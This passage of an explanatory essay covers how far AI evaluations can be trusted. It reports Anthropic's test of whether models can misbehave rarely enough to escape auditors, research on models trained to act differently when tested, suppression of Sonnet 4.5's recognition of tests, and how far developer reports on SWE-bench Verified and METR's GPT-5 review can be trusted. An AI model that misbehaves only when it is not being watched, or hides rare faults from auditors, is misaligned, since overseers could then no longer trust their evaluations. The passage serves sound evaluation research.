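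Rare behaviour is especially hard to exclude. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into its code once in a million requests. An auditor who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Anthropic therefore tested whether models could deliberately misbehave rarely enough to escape notice. It told them to produce a certain word at least once in simulated use, but never in the 10% of cases under test. No model did this reliably when the simulated use exceeded 1,000 requests. The result makes one kind of deliberate evasion less likely, but doesn't exclude a rare fault that no one intended.

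Researchers can at least check the method on models with planted faults. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act differently under test. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it believes the situation is real, so they can see whether suppressing its recognition of the test brings out that behaviour. Success would make the method more credible, though a model that learned to recognise tests during ordinary training might represent them differently.

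### How far to trust a developer's report

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI may have had a motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI helped create the benchmark, and its report includes evidence against its own model. More importantly, others can check OpenAI's claim, because the problems are public and OpenAI printed examples of the faulty tests. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

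Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment exactly, because the model's weights are private. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, the directions and the strength of the suppression. It published results that made its model look worse, along with controls and objections to its own interpretation, which are reasons to take the report seriously. But other scenarios or directions might still have given a figure higher than 8–9%.

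Outside evaluators still rely partly on information from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR says the answers made it more confident that its own results were not misleading.
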